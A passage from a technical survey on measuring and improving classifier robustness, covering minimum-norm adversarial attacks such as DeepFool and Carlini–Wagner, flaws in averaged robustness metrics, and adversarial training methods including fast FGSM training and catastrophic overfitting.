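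The argument also assumes that the altered input is valid. If an attack on 8-bit images treats brightness as continuous, the distance it finds can be smaller than any real image file allows. Carlini and Wagner therefore round each pixel to one of the 256 permitted values. If rounding makes the attack fail, they repair it by changing one pixel at a time.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a case in which a formula gives the exact distance. Suppose there are two labels, and the sign of a linear score f(x) = w·x + b decides between them. The decision boundary is then flat, the shortest route to it is perpendicular, and under the ℓ2 norm

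d(x) = |f(x)| ÷ ‖w‖

With w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x = (1, 1), the score is −3 and the length of w is 5, so the distance is 0.6. The smallest change that brings the score to zero is (0.36, 0.48).

A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly:

1. It computes the score and its gradient at the current point.
2. It treats the score as linear, with that gradient, and moves to the nearest point where the linear score would be zero.
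3. If the real label hasn't changed, it repeats the process from the new point.
4. Once the label changes, it stops and returns the sum of all the steps. Because the search often ends on the boundary itself, it enlarges this sum by 2% to make sure of crossing.

With more than two labels, DeepFool computes such a distance for every other label and moves the input towards the closest one. For the ℓ∞ norm, it divides by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient instead and changes every feature by the same amount.

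Each DeepFool step minimises the distance from the current point to an approximate boundary, not the distance from the original input to the real one. Suppose a classifier has a single feature and the score f(x) = 1 − x², and the input is x = 0.5. The nearest boundary is at 1, so the true distance is 0.5. The score at 0.5 is 0.75 and its slope is −1, so DeepFool moves 0.75 to the right and lands at 1.25. Because the label has changed, DeepFool stops there without searching for a closer point, and the estimate is 50% too high even before the extra 2%.

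Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. It is fast, usually needing fewer than three steps. On one MNIST network it took 110 milliseconds per image and found changes that averaged 20% of the image's ℓ2 norm. An older method, which solves a series of optimisation problems for each image, took more than four seconds and averaged 25%. Later attacks find smaller changes, and Pintor and colleagues describe DeepFool as fast but no longer competitive.

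### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The requirement that the label must change is hard to handle with gradients, because the label jumps from one value to another. Carlini and Wagner replace the requirement with a penalty. For a chosen wrong label t, the ℓ2 version of their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c × g(x + δ)

where g is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of t, or zero if that difference is negative. The penalty disappears once t has the highest score. From then on, only the distance term is left to reduce.

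The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the squared distance. Suppose there is one feature, changed by δ, and the penalty is 1 − 2δ until it reaches zero at δ = 0.5. With c = 0.2, the weighted total is lowest at δ = 0.2, so the search stops before it reaches an error. With any c of 0.5 or more, the total is lowest at δ = 0.5, where the nearest error is. On a real network, if c is large, the first steps go wherever the penalty falls fastest and distance has little effect on them, so the search can end at an adversarial example that is further away than necessary.

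Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. On MNIST, they tried 20 values of c per image, each with 10,000 gradient steps. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the smallest found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. Both distances come from the same attack, so these percentages don't measure how far either is from the true minimum.

The estimated distance depends heavily on the form of the penalty. Carlini and Wagner compared seven forms, and the best gave distances about a third of those from the worst, cross-entropy. The gradient of the cross-entropy penalty averaged about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, so a constant c large enough to start the search moving was far too large near the boundary. The difference in raw scores changes much more evenly along the way, so a single c can work for the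 whole search.

Since d(x) is the distance to the nearest error of any kind, an evaluator has to run the attack once for each wrong label and keep the smallest result. Random starting points near the original image reduce the risk of settling in a poor local minimum. The attack has a setting, κ, that makes it continue until the wrong label leads by a chosen amount. Distance estimates need κ = 0, because any higher value adds distance to make the error more confident.

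### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

Pintor and colleagues' attack doesn't need to search for c, because it adjusts its budget during a single run. Until it finds its first error, it sets the budget with DeepFool's linear approximation, adding margin ÷ gradient norm to the size of the current change. Afterwards it raises or lowers the budget by a fraction that starts at 0.05 or 0.3 and falls to 0.0001. It keeps the smallest successful change it has found.

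Unlike DeepFool, this attack keeps searching after its first success. On the one-feature example above, it would shrink the budget from 0.75 to close to 0.5. But the point it finds is only locally closest, and another part of the boundary may be closer.

Pintor and colleagues compared five minimum-norm attacks on 1,000 test images from each dataset. They gave each attack at least 1,000 evaluations of the model per run and chose its settings separately for every image. The table shows some of the median ℓ2 distances they found. FAB is the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack. Brendel–Bethge starts from an input that already has the wrong label and follows the boundary towards the original. DDN is an ℓ2-only forerunner of the Fast Minimum-Norm attack.

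| Attack | Undefended MNIST network | Adversarially trained MNIST network | Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 1.45 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.49 | 4.22 | 0.67 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 1.43 | 1.34 | 0.63 |
| DDN | 1.46 | 1.71 | 0.64 |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | 1.41 | 1.23 | 0.61 |

Every entry is an upper bound on the true median distance, so the lowest in each column is the closest to it. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the true median is at most 1.23, and the Carlini–Wagner attack overestimated it by a factor of at least 3.4. On the other two networks the attacks nearly agree, which suggests that their estimates are close to the true median, although attacks that rely on the same assumptions could all overestimate it.

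Fast Minimum-Norm, the newest attack, didn't always find the smallest distance. On another robust MNIST network, its median was 0.94, while DDN's was 0.79. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images may hinder their attack on such models. An evaluator who can run several attacks should therefore keep the smallest distance found for each input. The estimate also depends on an attack's settings. On the same network, FAB's median was 2.97 with settings chosen per image and 16.30 with one setting for the whole dataset. *Adversarial Pruning* recommends HO-FMN, a version of Fast Minimum-Norm that optimises its own settings.

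### Distances from a maximum-confidence attack

In the five-input example, attack A gave a distance of 0.06, its full budget, for every success. With a budget of 0.12, it would succeed on four inputs and give a distance of 0.12 for each, although the model would be the same. FGSM behaves this way under the ℓ∞ norm because it moves every pixel by its full budget, ε, except for pixels that reach the limits of black or white.

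The budget can even change which of two models looks more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured two ImageNet classifiers with both DeepFool and FGSM, expressing each perturbation as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm. For FGSM they used the smallest ε that made a network misclassify 90% of the images, so the images hardest to fool determined the distance for all the others.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM |
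|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.19% | 4.7% |

FGSM's figures are 13 and 25 times as large as DeepFool's, and the order of the networks is reversed. Part of the gap comes from using the ℓ2 norm, under which FGSM does badly because it changes nearly every pixel. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances on four smaller networks, FGSM's were still about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

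An iterative attack can stop as soon as the label changes, before it has used its whole budget, but software doesn't always allow this. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) examined IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used Python library. All of ART's versions of PGD continued to the full budget after the label had changed. ART also offers a metric called "Empirical Robustness", which is meant to stop certain iterative attacks early. Siedel and colleagues found that it worked only with an iterative form of FGSM and that other methods found smaller distances.

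Their remedy is to run PGD one step at a time, check the label after each step and stop at the first error. If the path crosses the boundary at 0.034 and each step is 0.01 long, the attack stops at 0.04. Smaller steps reduce this overshoot, but the attack needs more of them. The path may still lead to a distant part of the boundary.

An adversarial example from a maximum-confidence attack can also be refined by searching along the straight line between it and the original input. Pintor and colleagues do this when they start their attack from an input that is already adversarial. The search removes the extra distance that the attack added to increase confidence, but it still follows a direction found by maximizing confidence rather than minimizing distance.

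### When failures drop out of the average

So far the attack has succeeded on every input. When it doesn't, the evaluator needs a rule for the failures, and some rules turn an overestimate into an underestimate. Holistic AI's *Metrics*, a documentation page for the company's software library, gives this one:

empirical robustness = average of ‖x′ − x‖ ÷ ‖x‖ over the inputs whose predicted label changed

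If we ignore the division by ‖x‖, the score for the five-input example, with true distances of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.20, should be their mean, 0.08. An attack that finds the exact minimum for the first two inputs but fails on the rest gives a score of 0.03, because only its successes are averaged. That is less than half the correct value, even though both distances are exact.

Two errors with opposite signs are at work:

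average over successes − true mean = average overshoot on the successes + (true mean of the successes − true mean of all inputs)

The overshoot is always zero or positive, but the term in brackets is usually negative, because attacks tend to succeed on the inputs where the classifier is easiest to fool. For attack A, the overshoot was 0.023 and the term in brackets was −0.043, so its estimate was 0.06 instead of 0.08. The two errors could also cancel, so we can't tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

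Under this rule, a model's score can fall when the model becomes more robust. Suppose an exact attack with a budget of 0.06 succeeds on the first three inputs, giving a score of 0.037. If the model is then improved so that the third distance rises from 0.05 to 0.07, that input is no longer included in the average and the score falls to 0.03. If every distance rises above 0.06, there are no inputs left to average. Holistic AI's documentation gives a value of 0 in this case, although it also says that a higher score means a model is harder to fool. Conversely, a stronger attack that also reaches the fourth input, at 0.09, raises the original model's score from 0.037 to 0.05.

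Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST show the same effect in real data because they also averaged only over successful attacks. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen instances, separately targeting the easiest wrong label for each image, a random wrong label and the hardest one. The table compares their best penalty, which uses raw scores, with the same penalty computed from probabilities.

| Wrong label | Mean distance with scores (success rate) | Mean distance with probabilities (success rate) |
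|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.94 (100%) | 4.55 (80%) |
| Random | 3.47 (100%) | 3.22 (44%) |
| Hardest | 6.03 (100%) | 2.93 (18%) |

The distances in the middle column rise as the task gets harder, as expected. The distances in the last column fall because only the easiest cases remain in the average. A reader who saw only the distances for the hardest label would conclude that the probability version is twice as good an attack, although it failed on 82% of the instances.

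Holistic AI's documentation cites DeepFool, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged over the whole test set. DeepFool runs until the label changes, so it rarely fails. The difference appears when someone applies the formula to an attack with a fixed budget. The earlier *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) also uses the name "empirical robustness", for an unnormalized average over all inputs.

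| | Inputs that count | Divided by the input's norm? | Kind of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* | all training inputs | no | mean |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | all test inputs | yes | mean |
| Holistic AI | only those whose label changes | yes | mean |
| Pintor and colleagues | all test inputs | no | median |

The term "adversarial distance" is also ambiguous. Siedel and colleagues use it for the mean of d(x), but *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) uses it for a score between 0 and 1 that predicts how hard it will be to push an input towards a particular label.

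Dividing by ‖x‖ turns a distance into a proportion, which makes datasets with different scales easier to compare. But the same change then gives a smaller proportion on a brighter image. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 contributes 0.10 for an image with norm 5 and 0.05 for one with norm 10. Comparing the score with a budget ε therefore requires the norm of each input, and the formula is undefined for an input of all zeros. Shifting the data, for example by subtracting the average brightness from every pixel, changes ‖x‖ and therefore the score, even if the developer adapts the model so that every decision stays the same.

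Pintor and colleagues assign a distance of 0 to inputs the model already gets wrong. The mean distance over all inputs is then the clean accuracy multiplied by the mean distance over correctly classified inputs. A model with 80% clean accuracy and a mean distance of 0.10 on the inputs it classifies correctly would score 0.08. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measure the distance to any change in the predicted label, so a wrong answer that is hard to change raises the model's score.

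### Mean, median or minimum?

For the five distances in the example, the mean is 0.08, the median 0.05 and the minimum 0.02. If an attack succeeds on every input, all three can only err upward, because raising some values in a list can't lower its mean, median or minimum. Failed attacks and extreme values affect the three differently.

The mean uses every distance, so one very robust input can dominate it. It also has no finite value if an input has no adversarial example, or if the evaluator records a failure as infinity. Recording failures at the budget keeps the mean finite, but the estimate can then be too low or too high. With a budget of 0.045, an exact attack would give 0.02, 0.04 and three values of 0.045, for an average of 0.039 instead of 0.08, which is too low. If an approximate attack misses an example that exists within the budget, the value recorded for that input is too high.

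Pintor and colleagues set the distance to infinity when the attack fails on an input, so the median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs. In the example, an attack that fails only on the fifth input still gives the correct median of 0.05. One that fails on the last three gives infinity, which can't be mistaken for a measured distance. The median doesn't show how close the most vulnerable inputs are to an error. The distances 0.001, 0.001, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.20 have the same median, although two of the inputs are only 0.001 from an error.

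The minimum describes those worst inputs, but it depends on only one of them. If misclassified inputs count as 0, one mistake in the test set makes the minimum 0. Even if they are excluded, adding test inputs can lower the minimum but never raise it. When the minimum comes from an approximate attack, it shows that at least one input has an error at that distance, but smaller changes may also cause errors.

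### How far are attacks from the exact minimum?

Measuring the overshoot requires finding the true minimum. The 12% figure for the Carlini–Wagner attack in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* comes from an MNIST network with 72 hidden units and 97% accuracy. The test targeted all nine wrong labels for each of 10 images, giving 90 searches per network and norm. Each search started from the attack's result and used binary search with an exact solver, Reluplex, to locate the minimum to within 0.001. The paper's table covers only the searches that finished before the time limit.

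| Network and norm | Searches finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary training, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six finished searches are too few to support the 34.9%. In the first row, including the searches that ran out of time lowers the average gap to 6.0%, but only because the comparison then uses the best distance found so far, which may be well above the minimum. The attack's mean distance was 0.063 over all 90 searches and 0.042 over those that finished. The solver therefore tended to finish when the adversarial examples were close, and the gap for more distant ones is unknown.

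Individual gaps were often much larger than the average, with exact distances 30% or 40% below the attack's, because gradient descent began by moving away from the nearest example and then settled in a worse local minimum. Random steps before the search didn't help much, although a small step towards the true minimum let the search find it. An attack that did badly on one target label for an image often did badly on the others too. For one image of a 9, the gaps ranged from 21% to 47%. Trying all nine labels and keeping the closest result therefore helps less than it would if the errors were independent.

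A consistent overestimate does less harm to comparisons. On the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished for both networks, the attack's mean distance rose from 0.042 with ordinary training to 0.18 with adversarial training, a factor of 4.3. The exact mean distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack overestimated the distance by a similar proportion on both networks, so its ratio was nearly right.

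Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran a much larger comparison. They took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained nine small networks per dataset, combining three architectures with three training methods. For each image they kept the nearest ℓ∞ adversarial example found by any of seven methods, including PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, Brendel–Bethge and random noise. They then computed the minimum distance with the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. The experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

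The mean distance found by the attacks was 4.09% above the exact mean on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer, the figures were 4.65% and 2.04%. The difference between the attack distance and the exact distance was below 1/255, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel, for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. Because 1/255 is an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, even a difference of this size could matter for an input whose distance is close to the budget.

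The gap is smaller than in the earlier experiment, as we would expect from a pool of attacks, since one can succeed where another gets stuck. Three of the attacks, the basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD), Brendel–Bethge and Carlini–Wagner, gave results almost as consistent as all seven on most of the tests. Leaving out FGSM and the random noise made practically no difference.

Marro and Lombardi also point out that an overshoot does little harm if it is predictable. An attack that always overestimates the distance by 10% is as good as an exact one for many purposes, because we can divide by 1.1. In their data, a straight line fitted to the attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact ones, on average. But fitting such a line requires exact distances for the same network, which we don't have for large networks.

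The results may also look better than they would on harder cases. Marro and Lombardi excluded the examples for which the solver couldn't confirm the minimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. Their networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 ones labelled only 32% to 56% of unaltered images correctly. Gaps of a few per cent may not be typical of a single attack on a stronger model, since Carlini–Wagner overshot by a factor of 3.4 on the adversarially trained MNIST network.

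For networks too large for an exact solver, Siedel and colleagues tried to find upper and lower bounds on the distance. The upper bound for each image is the smaller of the distances found by two attacks. For the lower bound they used CLEVER, a method that samples points around the input and estimates from their gradients how quickly the scores can change. Dividing the lead of the current label's score by that rate gives a distance within which the label should not change. But the sample may miss the steepest gradient, so only the upper bound is guaranteed. They report that their attacks did well against comparable software, while CLEVER fell short of their expectations.

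## What makes an attack useful for hardening a model?

Hardening uses an attack to change the model, whereas adversarial accuracy and empirical robustness describe a finished one. The altered inputs only have to be good training data, so the attack can miss some adversarial examples, and those it finds needn't be the nearest. But training reduces the loss on whatever inputs the attack supplies, so it can make the attack fail without making the model robust.

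### Adding altered copies to the training data

The simplest way to harden a model is to train it, attack it on every training input, add the altered copies to the data and train again. In adversarial boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues instead attack the current tree ensemble on every training image before adding each tree, so that the altered copies are always made against the latest version of the model.

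Over 1,000 rounds, this takes almost 12 million attacks, so speed matters. At the speeds Cascioli and colleagues measured on another MNIST ensemble, that many attacks would take about 16 hours with an approximate attack and 20 days with an exact one. To find the best single-pixel change at each step, the greedy attack in adversarial boosting goes through each tree once, skips any branch that would require a second pixel to change, and adds up the effect of each remaining change across all the trees. This is faster than running the whole ensemble on every candidate image.

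The hardened ensemble needed deeper trees than the original, with up to six tests in a row instead of four, to keep its error rate acceptable. Its test error was then 0.20%, against 0.25% for the original. On 1,990 test images that is four errors instead of five, so hardening neither helped nor harmed ordinary accuracy by any meaningful amount. When Kantchelian and colleagues counted how many pixels an attacker had to change, the hardened ensemble came out ahead of all seven other models in their comparison. (This result relies on upper bounds, because the exact solver hadn't finished after a day on the hardened ensemble.)

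However, the hardened ensemble was easier to fool than the original under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The training attack changed a few pixels by any amount, so the ensemble was never trained on images in which many pixels had changed slightly. Hardening made it more resistant to changes in a few pixels but less resistant to slight changes in many.

### Min-max training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the same robust-training formula as Tjeng and colleagues, which chooses the parameters θ to minimise the average of the worst losses within the budget. It is a min-max problem, in which the inner maximisation is the attacker's task and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. For a neural network, the procedure repeats four steps:

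1. Take a small batch of training inputs.
2. Run PGD on each input against the current parameters, for a fixed number of steps.
3. Replace the inputs with their altered versions, keep the original labels, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ.
4. Move θ a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then go on to the next batch.

Step 3 treats the perturbation δ as fixed, although the worst δ changes with θ. This is valid at a true maximum, because a slight shift in δ there barely changes the loss. But PGD only finds a local maximum, and a much higher one might exist elsewhere within the budget.

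To compare the local maxima that PGD finds, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their losses were nearly equal, so one seems to be about as good as another for training. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does, though they can't rule out isolated maxima that PGD never reaches.

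Mądry and colleagues' best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. AutoAttack later lowered the CIFAR-10 figure by only about two points. Mądry's team also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, just as the hardened tree ensemble needed deeper trees.

### What the altered inputs have to provide

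Hardening with the min-max formula requires an attack that finds a point of high loss within the budget. Distance from x matters only for staying within that budget, so finding the nearest error has no added benefit. Proving that no adversarial example exists doesn't help either, because the proof doesn't locate the point of highest loss.

The altered images must still match their labels, however. Each copy keeps the label of its original, so if the budget is large enough to change the true class, the model learns from wrong labels. For instance, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image plain grey, so the training data could contain the same grey square labelled both "cat" and "dog".

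Missing an adversarial example matters less in hardening than in measurement, because the attack returns to the same input in every epoch (a complete pass through the training data). Suppose an attack misses 10% of the adversarial examples it tries to find. If the misses are random, it fails three times in a row on only one vulnerable input in 1,000. Its failed attempts are also usually still usable as training data.

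Repeating an attack over many epochs doesn't make up for misses that aren't random. If the attack always misses the same kind of perturbation, the model never trains on it.

Hardening a model with an attack slows training mainly because the attack requires extra gradients. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch. PGD with seven steps adds seven more, so training takes roughly eight times as long. A single-step attack only doubles the training time.

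### One step instead of seven

For several years researchers considered training with the single-step attack FGSM ineffective, because PGD broke the resulting models. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it with a small change, starting the attack from a random point within the budget rather than from the original image. The attack then takes one step and, if necessary, moves the result back inside the budget.

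The networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
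| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The table supports the claim that single-step training provides most of the robustness of PGD training in about a sixth of the time. Wong and colleagues go further and conclude that the two are equally effective. This holds if we compare their 46.06% with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues' network had achieved under a weaker test, but their own seven-step network is 4.63 points better than their best single-step one.

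They also advertise cutting training time from about 80 hours to six minutes, but only a small part of that reduction comes from the attack. They used a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which also speed up seven-step training. With those improvements, reaching 45% accuracy under PGD took 6.3 minutes with one step and 17.5 minutes with seven.

To check that PGD wasn't simply failing on these networks, Wong and colleagues tested two small MNIST networks with the exact method of Tjeng and colleagues. At a budget of 0.1, the exact adversarial accuracy was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after training with 40 steps of PGD. The single-step attack had therefore produced real robustness, at least on this easier task.

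Single-step training also worked on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, where it took 12 hours and reached 43.43% accuracy under PGD. "Free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient computation for both the attack and the model's update, took 52 hours and reached 43.28%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the single-step networks in the table have an accuracy of 0.00% under PGD. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes moderately robust at first, then loses all its robustness within an epoch or two.

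For example, suppose only one feature can change, by an amount δ between 0 and 1, and the loss is 4δ(1 − δ). At δ = 0 the loss rises as δ increases, so a single step of length 1 goes to δ = 1, where the loss is 0. This step skips the highest loss, at δ = 0.5. Training on the resulting point doesn't change the model because the loss there is already 0. An attack with steps of 0.25 would have reached the maximum after two steps.

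*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports such a collapse in a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so monitoring FGSM accuracy alone would have suggested that the network was improving.

They traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. FGSM finds the best perturbation if the gradient is the same throughout the allowed region. To measure how nearly this holds, they computed the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. Before that, PGD's average loss was never more than 5% above FGSM's, so one step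 worked almost as well as many.

An attack that takes little compute is enough for hardening as long as the loss stays close to linear within the budget. Training with the attack can destroy that linearity, and a larger budget makes this more likely. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255. With a random start it worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. "Free" training and training with two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger budgets.

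#### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it makes the training examples more varied. FGSM from the original image changes almost every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, which leaves out the values in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training on ten-step PGD examples in which they forced every pixel's change to +ε or −ε. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Intermediate changes were therefore unnecessary, as long as the signs were well chosen.

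Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Part of the step cancels the random displacement, and clipping to the budget removes some of the rest. For an image with d pixels and a step of size α, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation is at most

√d × √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, FGSM with a random start produces a perturbation of length about √d × 7/255, compared with √d × 8/255 for plain FGSM. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If that is why the random start helps, then a plain step of 7/255 with no randomness should work equally well, and it did. The shorter plain step is a slightly weaker attack than the full one, but training on it produced a considerably more robust network. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 45.35% for the shorter plain step, 45.60% for the random start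 and 36.35% for the full plain step.

#### Detecting and preventing the collapse

The collapse is easy to detect with a stronger attack. Wong and colleagues run five steps of PGD on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping early only partly fixed the first network in the table. It raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 38.86% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.18% to 71.14%.

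Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a penalty to the loss, called GradAlign, that grows as the gradient at an image becomes less aligned with the gradient at a nearby random point. With this penalty, FGSM training didn't collapse even at a budget of 32/255. But training with the penalty takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training, which uses up much of the time saved by using a fast attack.

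Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, looked for a remedy without this extra computation. They first compared the model's scores instead of gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then dropped the comparison and kept only the random noise, which they add to the image itself rather than to the perturbation. In their experiments, the noise alone prevented the collapse at large perturbation budgets.

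Nobody can yet predict exactly when a collapse will occur. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced one even in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero largely restored local linearity. On ImageNet, they saw no collapse at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, the opposite of what happened on CIFAR-10. They didn't repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

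The random seed can greatly affect how robust a trained model is. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues tested an older single-step method over ten seeds. It uses a more restricted random start and a shorter step than their own method. Accuracy under PGD averaged 34.58% with the older method, with a standard deviation of 36 points, and 86.21% with theirs, with a standard deviation of less than one point. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a low-compute training attack is safe to use.

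### Stopping soon after the first error

An attack that uses little compute may fail to find high losses, but an attack can also be too strong for training. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the predicted label has changed, and may push an altered cat image deep into the region that the network classifies as "dog". Training then requires the network to label this image "cat" while labelling the real dog images around it "dog".

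Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, therefore propose friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the model first misclassifies the input. A setting τ gives the number of extra steps, so with τ = 0 the attack stops as soon as the predicted label changes. If the label never changes, PGD runs to the end and returns the highest-loss input it found.

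The resulting adversarial examples lie just beyond the decision boundary, like those from a minimum-norm attack, though they are not necessarily the nearest ones. Networks had the highest clean accuracy when the attack stopped at once (τ = 0), but they were more robust when it went slightly further (τ = 1). Beyond τ = 2, accuracy under attack levelled off while clean accuracy continued to fall.

The table shows results for large CIFAR-10 networks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that uses both unaltered and altered images. The results for standard training and plain TRADES come from earlier publications.

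| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD | Accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly training, budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly training, budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES, budget 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
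| Friendly TRADES, budget 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At a training budget of 8/255, stopping early raised accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) by about two points and made little difference to accuracy under attack. Within both pairs of friendly networks in the table, the more robust one has the lower clean accuracy, so there is still a trade-off, although stopping early reduces it. The results therefore don't fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a model can gain robustness without losing clean accuracy.

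The apparent gain over standard training at 16/255 also depends on an old baseline. Wong and colleagues' seven-step network had a smaller architecture and reached 50.69% in a tougher PGD test, though its clean accuracy was only 82.46%. Against TRADES, a stronger baseline, the gain in accuracy under PGD is only half a percentage point.

Stopping early helps more when the training budget is large. On a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, standard training broke down at budgets above about 0.06, or 15/255. Friendly training still worked at larger budgets, although with τ = 3 it began to deteriorate above 0.09. Neither method did well against the Carlini–Wagner attack at these budgets, so some of the apparent robustness may be specific to PGD.

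Early stopping also saves computation, because a step or two is often enough to fool the network at the start of training. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps, so the training examples become harder without a planned schedule.

### Training on examples no attacker could produce

In image classification, an attacker can change each pixel separately. Other kinds of data have rules about which values can occur together. If a record of network traffic lists the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes, the third number must be the product of the first two. PGD does not enforce such rules, so its adversarial examples may correspond to nothing that an attacker could send. Attacks that enforce them are usually much slower, so training on the unrealistic examples is appealing if the protection carries over to realistic ones.

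Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared hardening with realistic and unrealistic examples on three tasks. Within each task, they used the same number of each kind, then attacked the hardened models with a realistic attack.

- **Botnet traffic.** The classifier looks for traffic from networks of hijacked computers. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes related features together so that they remain consistent. The unrealistic one is PGD, which stops at the first error as in friendly training.
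- **Text.** DeepWordBug, the unrealistic attack, introduces misspellings such as "pKorly" for "poorly". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms.
- **Malware.** The realistic attack, AIMED, modifies Windows programs and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. This also ensures that the label "malware" remains correct. The unrealistic attacks change only the list of features that the classifier sees.

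The table gives each classifier's accuracy under the realistic attack. For text, it gives accuracy against PWWS, which wasn't used to harden any of the models. The unrealistic training examples for malware come from PGD.

| Task | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
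| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News articles | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
| Malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

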